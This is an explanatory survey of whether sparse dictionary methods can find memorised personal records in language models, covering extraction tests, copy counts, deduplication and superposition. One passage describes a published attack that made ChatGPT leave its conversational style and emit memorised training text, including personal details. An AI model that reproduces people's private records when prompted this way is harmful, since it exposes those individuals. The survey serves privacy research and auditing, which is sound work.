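# Whether sparse dictionary methods can locate memorised personal data in language models

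## What would it mean to locate a memorised personal record with a sparse dictionary?

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given a passage. Developers train these models on very large collections of web pages, emails, books and code, which include personal details. Suppose a user types "The email address of Jane Roe is" and the model supplies her real address because it appeared on a web page in the training data. The model has reproduced a personal record, meaning a specific fact tied to one identifiable person. Sparse dictionary methods rewrite a model's internal state, a long list of numbers, as a short list of active components. If one of those components corresponded to Jane Roe's address and little else, an engineer could find the record inside the model and perhaps switch it off.

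A company that has agreed to delete one person's data would rather remove that data from its model than retrain the whole model. Auditors want to know, before a model is released, which records it can reproduce. Developers want to stop a model from leaking records while it is running. Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) pursued this last aim with a sparse dictionary in *PrivacyScalpel*, and attacked their models with prompts of exactly the form above.

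### Copied, guessed or memorised

A correct address is weak evidence of memorisation because a model can produce it in other ways, most simply by copying it from the prompt. For example, a user might paste in an email thread that contains the sender's address and then ask for it. *TRAP* (2026) uses medical cases to separate copying from memorisation. Its open-book questions include the patient's case, from which a model can work out the diagnosis. Its closed-book questions give only the patient's identifier, so a correct diagnosis must come from the training data or a lucky guess.

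Copying can also be partial. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measure how much of the answer the prompt already contains. They strip punctuation and capitals, find the longest run of characters that the prompt and the target share, and divide its length by the length of the target:

$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{longest shared run of } s \text{ and } p}{\text{length of } s}$$

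If the prompt lists a fax number of 555-0142 and the target is the phone number 555-0143, six of seven digits match and the overlap score is 0.86. Luo and colleagues gave a 13-billion-parameter multilingual model the text that came before each phone number in its training data. The numbers it reproduced had an average overlap of 0.85 with the prompt, compared with 0.18 for those it didn't.

A model can also sometimes guess a real address without having memorised it, because many addresses combine a first name, a last name and a popular mail service. When Luo and colleagues supplied little more than a name, about 80% of the addresses that their models got right were Gmail addresses, and the part before the @ sign nearly matched the name. At equal overlap between prompt and address, the model recovered addresses absent from the training data about as often as those it had been trained on. They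 conclude that most reported leakage of this kind is pattern completion. However, their filter admits only low-overlap cases, so it misses addresses that are both memorised and easy to guess.

Older evidence shows that some memorisation remains after such controls. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) tested GPT-Neo models on 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails, which were in the models' training data. The test excluded Enron's own addresses because they follow an obvious pattern. On the largest model tested, with 2.7 billion parameters, the bare prompt "the email address of … is" produced the correct address only once. A prompt that imitated the header of a forwarded message succeeded 40 times (1.24%), but its success rate was only 0.19% on an equally large set of addresses that were not in the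 training data. The gap between these two rates indicates memorisation. The opening example is therefore possible but, at least for these small models, unusual.

Huang and colleagues call it memorisation when a passage from the training data prompts the model to produce the detail, and association when an outsider can get it with their own prompt, usually one containing the person's name. Jane Roe's case is association. The two overlap, and *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) acknowledges that association may always depend on some memorisation.

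A stricter definition compares models. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, restate an existing measure called counterfactual memorisation. For a training example $x$, it is the average accuracy on $x$ of models whose training data included $x$, minus the average accuracy on $x$ of models whose training data did not. If both groups do well, the text was predictable anyway. The drawback is expense, since each example needs its own retrained models. Tiwari and colleagues offer a cheaper substitute that needs only the finished model. It compares the probability of the continuation $s$ after its own prefix $p$ with its average probability after unrelated prefixes:

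$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)}$$

"John Doe" is a likely continuation of "The murder was committed by", but it is also likely after many other openings, so the ratio is low. By this criterion, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that ordinary tests had labelled memorised in the largest Llama and OPT models were just common sequences. That share may not carry over to personal records, because the sequences tested were general text, and one person's phone number is among the least common strings.

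Here, a record is memorised if the model can reproduce it because the text was in its training data, and could not have guessed it from general patterns or copied it from the prompt.

### How researchers count a leak

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce its training text. In the standard test, described in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024), the tester splits a training document into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether the output matches the suffix token for token. Tokens are the words or fragments of words in which models read and write text. This test measures discoverable extraction, and it requires access to the training data. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) distinguishes this from extractable memorisation, where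 an adversary without that access finds a prompt that makes the model reproduce the text.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, applied the discoverable version to personal data. They took 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile, a public training collection, and prompted models with up to 80 of the tokens before each one. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, including about 20% of the email addresses and under 5% of the phone numbers. These counts are not adjusted for hints in the prefix, so by the standard of Luo and colleagues some of the successes may be copies or guesses.

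An exact match is also a narrow criterion. Subramani and colleagues add a score for near misses. They divide the number of single-character edits needed to correct the output by the length of the true string, then subtract the result from one. A ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit scores 0.9, even though it would not reach the right person. Satvaty and colleagues point to the opposite problem. A model might disclose John Smith's real number in a sentence that appears nowhere in the training data, and a verbatim comparison of whole sentences would miss it.

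The way a model chooses its words matters too. Most tests use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and always gives the same output. Hayes and colleagues show a case in which greedy decoding followed a 50-token suffix correctly for 36 tokens and then failed, because the right token ranked second. Random sampling, which sometimes picks a lower-ranked token, produced the whole suffix with a probability of 16.2% per attempt. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p_z$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

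$$1-(1-p_z)^n$$

With a 16.2% chance of success per attempt, four attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, and fourteen raise it above 90%. A test that uses greedy decoding would record this text as safe.

### Activations and superposition

A model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector with information from earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies small models whose activations hold 512 or 1,024 numbers. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the final vector. So after "The email address of Jane Roe is", the activations have to carry whatever makes the first characters of the address likely.

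Reading a vector's values one at a time rarely helps. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single unit in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the model represents things as directions, each a fixed pattern of values across the whole vector, and uses more directions than the vector has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. These nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other slightly. The interference stays tolerable if only a few are in use at once, which is why Cunningham and colleagues treat sparse activity as a precondition of superposition.

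Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are in some basic sense made of such directions or whether the directions are a convenient description. This matters in practice for personal data, because nobody can find a direction for Jane Roe's address if the model doesn't have one.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

A dictionary is a learned set of directions whose weighted sums approximate a model's activations, with only a few directions in use each time. The usual tool for learning one is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train separately, on activations collected from a finished language model. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the first half, the encoder, turns an activation $x$ into a list of strengths $z$:

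$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ hold numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

A feature is one entry of the dictionary. It consists of a direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and a strength on each token. A feature fires on a token when its strength there is above zero. Dictionaries have more features than activations have dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed 512-dimensional activations mainly into 4,096 features, and in their largest run into 131,072.

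Training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The dictionary's training loss has two terms. The first is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks.

A toy case shows the trade-off. Take activations of three numbers and a dictionary of four features, with directions $d_1=(1,0,0)$, $d_2=(0,1,0)$, $d_3=(0,0,1)$ and $d_4=(0,\,0.6,\,0.8)$, and set the offset to zero. Let the activation be $x=(2.1,\,3.0,\,3.9)$. If the encoder gives feature 1 a strength of 2, feature 4 a strength of 5 and the others zero, the decoder returns

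$$2\,d_1 + 5\,d_4 = (2,0,0)+(0,3,4) = (2,3,4)$$

The squared error is $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$. With $\lambda=0.1$ the penalty is 0.7, for a total of 0.72. Features 1, 2 and 3 could rebuild the same activation perfectly, at strengths 2.1, 3.0 and 3.9, but the penalty alone would be 0.90. Training therefore favours the two-feature version, which leaves a reconstruction error of $(0.1,\,0,\,-0.1)$. This error is small, but it may still contain important information. Feature 4 might represent "an email address comes next", while the information specific to Jane Roe is in the reconstruction error.

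Gao and colleagues use a variant called TopK, which goes back to Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). The encoder keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets all others to zero. The researcher therefore sets the number of active features directly, and the loss is the squared error with no L1 penalty. This avoids a side effect of the penalty, which pushes every strength towards zero, including those of features that should be strong. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. Large dictionaries tend to contain many dead features, which have stopped firing. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. Up to 90% of features died in runs without countermeasures, compared with 7% in the largest dictionary with them.

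### Two meanings of "sparse"

The sparsity an SAE looks for is different from the rarity of a record in the training text, so an SAE is not necessarily suited to finding a record such as Jane Roe's address, even if it is rare. "Sparse" can refer to either of two measures. Per-token sparsity is how few features are active on any one token, while firing frequency is the share of all tokens on which a given feature is active. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for low-level Local Image Descriptors* (2013) calls the first population sparsity and the second lifetime sparsity.

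The L1 penalty and the TopK rule act on the number of features that fire on each token. They constrain how often each feature fires across tokens only on average. If exactly $k$ of $n$ features fire on each token, the firing frequencies of all features add up to $k$, and their mean is $k/n$. With 1,000 features and ten active per token, the mean is 1%. TopK allows every feature to fire on 1% of tokens, but it also allows nine features to fire on every token while the other 991 share the remaining place and fire on about 0.1% of tokens each.

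Features in real dictionaries fire at very different rates. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a family of features that were active on more than 90% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds that some features that fire on more than 10% of tokens have an identifiable function, such as raising the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark built on published dictionaries, discarded features that fired on fewer than one in 100,000 tokens. A feature for one private person's address would probably fall below that threshold.

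Researchers can force each feature to fire rarely. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) did this for image models by keeping only the top few percent of each unit's activations across each training batch and setting the rest to zero. The SAE objectives above include no such constraint. They reward accurate reconstruction with few features active at a time, so training should produce a feature for a rare record only if it helps with that. How often a record would have to recur for this to happen, and how often personal records do recur, are separate questions.

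### Four tests of locating

Bricken and colleagues require that people can describe when a useful feature fires, and that changing the feature has downstream effects consistent with that description. These requirements lead to four tests when applied to a single person's record and extended to records nobody has thought to look for.

1. The firing test: the feature fires when the model recalls the record.
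2. The specificity test: it stays silent on other people's records of the same type.
3. The intervention test: changing the feature changes recall of that record and little else.
4. The discovery test: the search also works for records that nobody named in advance.

The firing test should look at the token just before the address begins, where the model has to predict what follows. A feature that fires on the characters of the address itself may reflect only that the model is processing an address, and it would also fire on one that a user had just pasted in. The feature should also fire under different wordings that elicit the same record, such as the plain question and the forwarded-message header that Huang and colleagues tried.

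The specificity test separates a record-level feature, which responds to one person's record and little else, from a type-level feature, which responds to a kind of data, such as email addresses in general. The test has to compare close neighbours, such as two similar addresses, because a type-level feature can also distinguish addresses from ordinary prose. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examines why a model might memorise john.mccarthy@gmail.com and not john.williams@gmail.com, and reports that overlap with text seen later in training largely predicts which addresses surface. A record-level feature for the first address would have to stay inactive on the second. Written labels can't establish that a feature is this specific, because they can be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop",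 yet scored well under the much broader explanation "stop". A feature for one address could likewise be labelled "email addresses", and only its activity on similar addresses would show that it was record-level.

For the intervention test, researchers run the model while either setting the feature to zero (ablation) or adding or subtracting its direction (steering). The feature passes only if the model stops producing Jane Roe's address but still produces other memorised addresses and keeps its general abilities. The test also needs a random-direction control, which changes the activations by the same amount along a random direction. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) shows that a large enough push in almost any direction can make an address less probable, so a drop in probability alone is weak evidence about the chosen feature.

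The discovery test is the most demanding. If a tester already has Jane Roe's name and address, prompting the model is an easier way to learn whether it reproduces them. A dictionary would add something new if it could find records that nobody had listed. Any such list is bound to be incomplete, since Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile alone contains about 12.6 million occurrences of email addresses. Most existing measures of memorisation start from a known record. Tiwari and colleagues state that theirs audits known pairs of prefix and continuation and does not search for unknown ones. An SAE, by contrast, learns its features without labels, and *Position* (2025) argues for using SAEs to discover unknowns. To pass the test, a search would have to go from features to candidate records with no names supplied, and someone would then have to confirm against the training data that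 the candidates are real.

Different users need different tests. A company handling a deletion request already knows which record to remove, so it doesn't need the discovery test. It does need specificity and a clean intervention, or it will damage other people's data along with the requester's. A developer who wants to prevent leaks can use a type-level feature, if they accept that the model will also be worse at giving out a shop's public contact address. An auditor who wants to know what a model has memorised, and has no list to start from, needs the discovery test.

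## Are memorised personal records rare in the training data, or repeated?

A memorised record can be repeated in the training data and still be rare compared with the whole training set. Language models seldom memorise text that appears only once in training, and the records that researchers extract most reliably tend to be repeated ones. Looking for a record-level feature makes most sense if a memorised record is rare. One person's address should appear in very little text, so a feature for it should almost never fire.

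### What counts as a copy

Suppose Jane Roe and a colleague take turns writing ten emails, and every reply quotes all the earlier messages. Jane writes first and signs each of her five messages with her phone number. If a training set includes only the tenth email, the number occurs five times in one document. If it includes all ten, the number occurs 30 times across ten documents. Developers may also train a model on the same data more than once, which multiplies the number of times the model is exposed to each copy.

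Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, measured how rare a memorised string is by counting the training documents that contain it. They attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on web pages, by generating large amounts of text and checking the most suspicious samples against the web and the training data. They call a string *k-eidetic memorised* if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most $k$ training documents. An extractable string that occurs hundreds of times, but only on one page, therefore has $k=1$, the strongest form of memorisation on this scale. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses the same definition and treats a name and phone number found in only a few documents as a more serious privacy concern than a frequent word.

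A string with $k=1$ appears in only one training document, but it can be repeated many times within that document. Carlini and colleagues (2020) list nine random-looking strings that GPT-2 had memorised from one document each, with between 10 and 311 occurrences per string. Training also went through the data about 12 times, so even the least repeated of these strings was processed roughly 120 times. The same study recovered the usernames of six people from a chat log that appeared in one document. Chat logs usually print a username beside every message, so these names probably occurred many times too.

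One page in GPT-2's training data allowed a more direct test, because it repeated some links to Reddit discussions far more often than others. The researchers gave the model the links' shared opening and sampled 10,000 continuations. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced every link that occurred at least 33 times on the page. It produced none of the three listed examples that occurred 8 or 17 times, even with extra help. The smallest version produced no links from the shared opening alone. Each link appeared in only one document, so counting the documents that contained it could not have predicted whether the model would reproduce it.

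### How extraction rises with the number of copies

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of repetition on a larger scale in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They grouped exactly repeated sequences in the Pile by number of occurrences, from 2 to about 900, with 1,000 sequences per group at each length tested. They then ran the standard prefix-and-suffix test on GPT-Neo models, using the last 50 tokens of each sequence as the suffix.

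The share of sequences that the models completed rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of occurrences, so going from 5 occurrences to 50 would add about as much as going from 50 to 500. With 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6% of the sequences that occurred 100 times. To see how many sequences a model could complete without memorising them, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had different training data. It completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

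That experiment shows what a model can reproduce when the tester already has the preceding text. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) measured what models reproduce without such a prompt. The researchers let models generate text freely, counted how often each 100-character training sequence appeared, and scaled the counts to an output the size of the training data. The models produced a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy, compared with ten times as often for a model that simply replayed its training data. They rarely produced sequences with a single copy.

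Kandpal and colleagues leave this steep rise unexplained, but part of it may be simple arithmetic. To produce a string, a model has to get every token right, so the probability of the whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose extra copies raise the average probability per token from 0.5 to 0.7. For a string of 20 tokens, the probability of the whole string then rises by a factor of

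$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.5}\right)^{20} \approx 840$$

A modest improvement on each token can therefore turn a string that almost never appears in the output into one that appears regularly. So the model may have learned something from a single copy even if extraction fails.

Copy count isn't the only influence on whether a model can complete a sequence from its training data. Carlini and colleagues (2022) found that their 6-billion-parameter model got some sequences wrong even though they occurred thousands of times, often by a few unimportant characters. The model also completed some infrequent sequences, most of which were easy to continue. In T5, a family of models that fill in missing words, sequences with 138 to 158 occurrences were easier to complete than those with 159 to 196. The less frequent group was mostly blank space.

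### Biographies planted at known copy counts

These results all come from text that happened to repeat, and repeated text differs from unique text in other ways. For example, licences and advertisements are more formulaic than private letters. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by assigning copy counts at random. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They invented people and wrote each one a short biography from a template, with a birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and random identification code. They planted each biography 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. Every copy was a separate document, so the copy counts below are document counts. They also removed existing documents that matched the planted text, to keep the counts accurate.

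One of their tests was membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data. The simplest version checks how probable the model finds the text. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen planted biography looks more familiar to the model than a randomly chosen one it never saw, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the models trained on 500 billion tokens, the scores were:

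| Copies of the biography | 1-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.696 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.928 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With one copy in the training data, the best of the four methods scored only 0.571 on the larger model. Some of that small advantage may be chance, since for book passages planted once, the simple method scored 0.539 on the larger model and 0.522 on a comparison model that had never seen those passages.

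Detecting a biography is easier than extracting a detail from it. Wei and colleagues also asked their models to supply missing details, either by choosing among candidates or by writing the answer. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was close to 100% accurate with only 16 copies of a biography in its training data, provided the prompt contained most of that biography. It was much less accurate when the prompt contained only the person's name. A model can therefore memorise a record from 16 copies, even though someone who knows little more than the person's name would struggle to extract it.

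Recall also varied between details in the same biography. The models could often write out an email address under every kind of prompt, but no prompt that gave only a name produced the identification code. Even models that had never been trained on the biographies guessed some nationalities correctly from names, so the versions planted zero times are an essential baseline. Models trained on the planted biographies also assigned higher probabilities to unseen ones than the comparison models did, because they had learned the template. A dictionary feature that reflected this type-level learning would fire on invented people who were not in the model's training data.

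The number of copies needed for memorisation depends on the model and how it was trained. At the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion, and larger models memorised more than smaller ones. The finished model had not retained planted text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised more when the copies appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. GPT-2's threshold of about 33 occurrences is therefore a poor guide to a current model, which may be far larger, train on far more data and see most of it only once.

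Text that appears only once in training can still affect a model. The *Hubble* models trained on 100 billion tokens answered questions from three standard tests more accurately if the question and its answer had appeared once in training. On two of the tests the model only had to prefer the right option, which takes a much smaller change than producing an email address character by character. Kandpal and colleagues found that their membership tests were close to chance on average for generated sequences with a single copy in the training data. But when they set the strongest test to wrongly flag only 0.1% of new text, it still identified about 10% of these sequences, 100 times the rate of random guessing. So a few single-copy texts are clearly detectable, though these sequences are an unusual group because the model had already generated them.

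A model that rarely memorises single-copy records can still hold data about many people. Subramani and colleagues estimate that email addresses occur 12.6 million times in the Pile. If a tenth of those occurrences were single-copy addresses and a model had memorised one in a thousand of them, it would hold about 1,260 such addresses. Both proportions are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

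A repeated record is still rare among all the text a model reads. Even 256 copies in 100 billion tokens amount to one per 390 million tokens. This rarity affects how large a dictionary would have to be to include the record.

### Deduplication and near-duplicates

If repetition drives memorisation, removing repeats should reduce it. Developers commonly delete web pages that are exact copies of other pages, but this leaves quotations, advertisements and paragraphs that recur on otherwise different pages. Kandpal and colleagues compared two models of 1.5 billion parameters trained on C4, a large collection of web text. The training data for one of them had also been stripped of repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. In a million samples, the ordinary model reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data, while the model trained on deduplicated text reproduced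 68,090, about 20 times fewer.

This procedure protects personal records less than these figures suggest, because a phone number or an email address is much shorter than 50 tokens. If Jane Roe's number appears on 60 pages and the surrounding text differs each time, the procedure leaves all 60 copies in place.

Carlini and colleagues (2022) found a related weakness in models from the same family. Among sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, deduplication cut the share the model completed from 3.6% to 1.2%, but it made no difference for sequences that occurred more than about 100 times. They suspect the procedure missed many near-duplicates, which are passages that differ by a few words or characters. A search for exact repeats would treat two versions of a contact page as different text if only the date at the bottom had changed.

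The *Hubble* suite includes a direct test of reworded copies. Wei and colleagues used another language model to rewrite each biography as many times as its assigned copy count, and kept only rewrites that preserved every personal detail, so the same details recurred in different wording. On the easiest test, in which the 8-billion-parameter model was given the rest of the biography and chose the missing detail from a list, accuracy fell from 100% with identical copies to 89% with reworded ones. With only a name in the prompt, the model trained on reworded biographies was more accurate than the one trained on identical copies at high copy counts. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no such benefit when it had to write the answer itself.

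For a personal record, then, the most relevant count is how often the detail appears with the person, in any wording, because counting only identical sentences can give a number that is far too low. The experiment also matters for the firing test, which checks whether a feature responds when different wordings elicit the same record. A model that learned a record from identical copies may recall it only after the original wording, so a feature could pass or fail depending on the tester's choice of prompt.

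### How much real leakage is memorisation at all?

Planted biographies can show the effect of repetition, but not how many real people's records a model has memorised. Early attacks gave indirect evidence of this. Of the 604 memorised samples that Carlini and colleagues (2020) confirmed in GPT-2, 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. Another 54 were licences, terms of use or copyright notices, and 25 were religious texts.

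Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted more than 10,000 training examples from the 2023 version of ChatGPT for about $200. Their prompts made the chatbot drop its conversational style and produce text resembling web pages. Of the outputs they tested for personal details, 16.9% contained memorised ones. That figure comes from one attack on one old model. It does not measure how often ordinary users would have seen such data, or how many copies of each record the training data contained.

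Luo and colleagues' cue-controlled study, which measures how much of the answer the prompt already gives away, suggests a much lower rate for typical records. They tested names, email addresses and phone numbers from web pages in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens that preceded each item in the training data, their largest model reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). Among cases with low overlap between prompt and answer, the success rate was nearly zero in every language. The few exceptions included one email address in the Belarusian sample that had no overlap with its prompt and a phone number in the English sample with an overlap of 0.20. These are better candidates for memorisation, but they don't prove it without a comparison model.

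The researchers also asked the models for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone. The largest model produced 140 real addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. None matched the items it had reproduced in the other tests, and many outputs were generic, such as addresses beginning with "info@". Eight membership tests on passages containing email addresses mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.60. The researchers repeated the reproduction tests with the Enron emails on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, which reproduced 333 addresses. The average overlap between these addresses and their prompts was 0.77, compared with 0.55 for the addresses it missed.

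These findings are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues, whose membership scores for biographies planted once or a few times were similarly low. We would expect this result if most of the web records in the cue-controlled study occurred only a few times. But the study doesn't break its results down by copy count, so it can't show whether the low-overlap successes were repeated records, or whether a frequently copied number would have been extractable under the same controls. The low average could include a small group of heavily repeated records that the model has memorised well.

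### Three cases compared

The evidence suggests treating three kinds of text separately:

| | A record seen once | A record copied tens or hundreds of times | A licence or Bible verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A private address on one web page | A phone number in an email signature | The standard text of a software licence |
| Where the copies are | One place in one document | In one document or spread over many | In very many documents |
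| Extraction | Rare, and detection is usually near chance | Often possible with the surrounding text, harder with only a name | Often possible at length |
| Effect of deduplication | None, as there is nothing to remove | Partial, because short details in varied text survive | Large for exact copies, smaller for variants |
| Effect of leaving one document out of training | The model loses whatever it learned from it | Small if other documents contain the record | Close to none |

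The middle column covers two situations. If all the copies of a number are in one document, leaving out that document removes the record entirely, even if the number occurred 300 times. If the copies are spread over 300 documents, leaving out one changes very little. An engineer searching for a feature wants to know how many times the number occurs, because that determines how often the model was trained on it. A company that has to honour a deletion request also needs to know how many documents contain it.

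Licences and verses belong in the comparison because they are the clearest examples of verbatim recall. Carlini and colleagues (2020) extracted the complete text of several licences from GPT-2. In the 2022 experiments, GPT-Neo models of every size correctly completed some passages, including open-source licences.

### Is widely repeated text memorised?

Researchers disagree about whether reciting a licence or a Bible verse should count as memorisation. On one view it should, because the model produces a long passage word for word when given the beginning. Used this way, the term describes a behaviour and doesn't imply a fault, since a good language model ought to be able to recite the Bible or the US constitution. The simplest mechanism for reciting a passage would recognise one exact series of words and predict the next word, which is much more specific than anything a model needs for grammar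 or general knowledge.

The opposing view starts from the purpose of training, which is to predict new text of the same kind. A famous verse appears in many documents, so it could well appear in a new one. Learning it is like learning that "of" often follows "because", only with a longer phrase. On this view, memorisation means learning something true of the training sample but not of text in general, such as a string that occurs in one training document and would almost never occur in another. One way to look for it is to compare the model's performance on its training data and on new text from the same source.

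This second definition works badly for privacy. If Jane Roe's phone number appears on 50 web pages, it might also appear on a fifty-first, so a model that recites it has learned a true pattern of the web, but it has still disclosed her number. A definition that excludes this case would also exclude the records that models are most likely to leak.

Counterfactual memorisation measures how much worse a model performs on a text when that text is left out of the training data, so researchers don't have to decide what is typical of text in general. According to Kandpal and colleagues, earlier work found that the texts scoring highest on this measure were unusual but simple enough for a model to learn from a single example, which is further evidence that models can memorise text that appears only once in the training data.

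When applied to one document at a time, the measure can also miss records that a model has memorised from near-duplicates, which is a more serious problem than the expense of retraining models. For example, 100 pages might give Jane Roe's number in slightly different words, and a model trained on all of them might recall it 95% of the time. A model trained on any 99 of the pages would probably do just as well, so each page would score about zero. If a model trained on none of them never recalls the number, the 100 pages together would score 0.95.

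The obvious remedy is to leave out every document that contains the number, but it is hard to know where to stop. Leaving out every document about Jane Roe's employer, and then every document about her industry, would make the model worse at answering questions about that industry, but this would not mean that it had merely memorised the subject. One proposal is to treat a text as memorised if a simple rule picks out a small number of documents and leaving them out destroys the model's performance on that text. It treats the model as having generalised if the rule itself needs an understanding of the subject. The number of documents has to be small because a simple rule such as "leave out every document containing the word *the*" would ruin any model.

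Personal records fit this boundary well. "Every document that contains this phone number" is a simple rule, and it usually selects a tiny part of the training data. The rule for a Bible verse is just as simple but selects far more documents, so whether the verse fits depends on how many documents one may remove.

The choice of definition affects which examples to use when testing a dictionary. Verses and licences are convenient because models recite them reliably, and there is some reason to expect features for them because repeated data points get their own directions in a toy model. But they occur far more often than almost any private person's details. A feature that fires on the opening of a famous verse would show that a dictionary can capture verbatim recall, but it would be weak evidence that the same dictionary has a feature for a phone number that appears 50 times in the training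 data, and weaker still for an address that appears once.

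## Does a model store a memorised record as a feature of its own?

Nobody appears to have shown that a language model gives a memorised record a direction of its own. This is possible in theory, and a small artificial network does it with examples that recur in its training data, but the most closely related experiments suggest that recall in language models is less neatly organised.

### Why one record could have its own direction

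The simplest way for a network to memorise texts would be a lookup table, with one unit per text that recognises its opening and triggers the right continuation. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) point out in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that this would be extremely inefficient, because each unit would be useful for only one text. Superposition offers a more efficient way. Two memorised texts hardly ever come up at the same moment, so the directions that represent them could share the same space with little interference.

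A direction for a single training example is active only on that example, so no useful direction could be active less often. By this argument, a direction for Jane Roe's phone number suits superposition better than one for a broad category such as email addresses, which appear often.

This is an argument about firing frequency, not per-token sparsity, so it doesn't imply that a sparse autoencoder would learn the direction.

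### A network with two hidden dimensions

Henighan and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data. Each training example is a list of 10,000 numbers, called input features, which represent properties a real input might have. Each feature is zero with a probability of 0.999 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so an example has about ten nonzero features on average. They then scaled every example to the same vector length.

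The network compresses an example $x$ into two numbers, $h$, and tries to rebuild all 10,000 from them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one input feature, and $h$ is the point in the plane that represents a whole example. Training adjusts $W$ and the offsets $b$ to reduce the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$ across $T$ training examples. Two numbers can't carry 10,000 independent values, so $h$ can keep only some of the information in $x$, and training determines which.

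With a small training set, the columns of $W$ are scattered irregularly, but the examples are evenly spaced around a circle, each in its own direction.

Two dimensions are enough for this because of the ReLU. When the network rebuilds one example, each of the others leaks into the output in proportion to the cosine of its angle with that example. With five examples on the circle, each nearest neighbour leaks in at 31% of the strength of the correct one. A negative offset cancels the leak, and the ReLU sets anything below zero to zero, so only the correct example remains. With 30 examples, each nearest neighbour leaks in at 98%, and the network needs much longer vectors to keep the correct example distinct. Given unlimited numerical precision, it could memorise any number of examples in this way, provided they were at right angles to one another.

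With a large training set, the network represents input features instead. It gives five of them strong directions, arranged as a pentagon, and largely ignores the other 9,995. At intermediate sizes, neither description fits well. As the training set grows, the error on new examples rises and then falls, a pattern known as double descent.

### Measuring the space each example gets

To track this change, Henighan and colleagues calculated a dimensionality for each training example, which is roughly the share of the hidden space that the example has to itself:

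$$D_i = \frac{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{h}_i\cdot h_j)^2}$$

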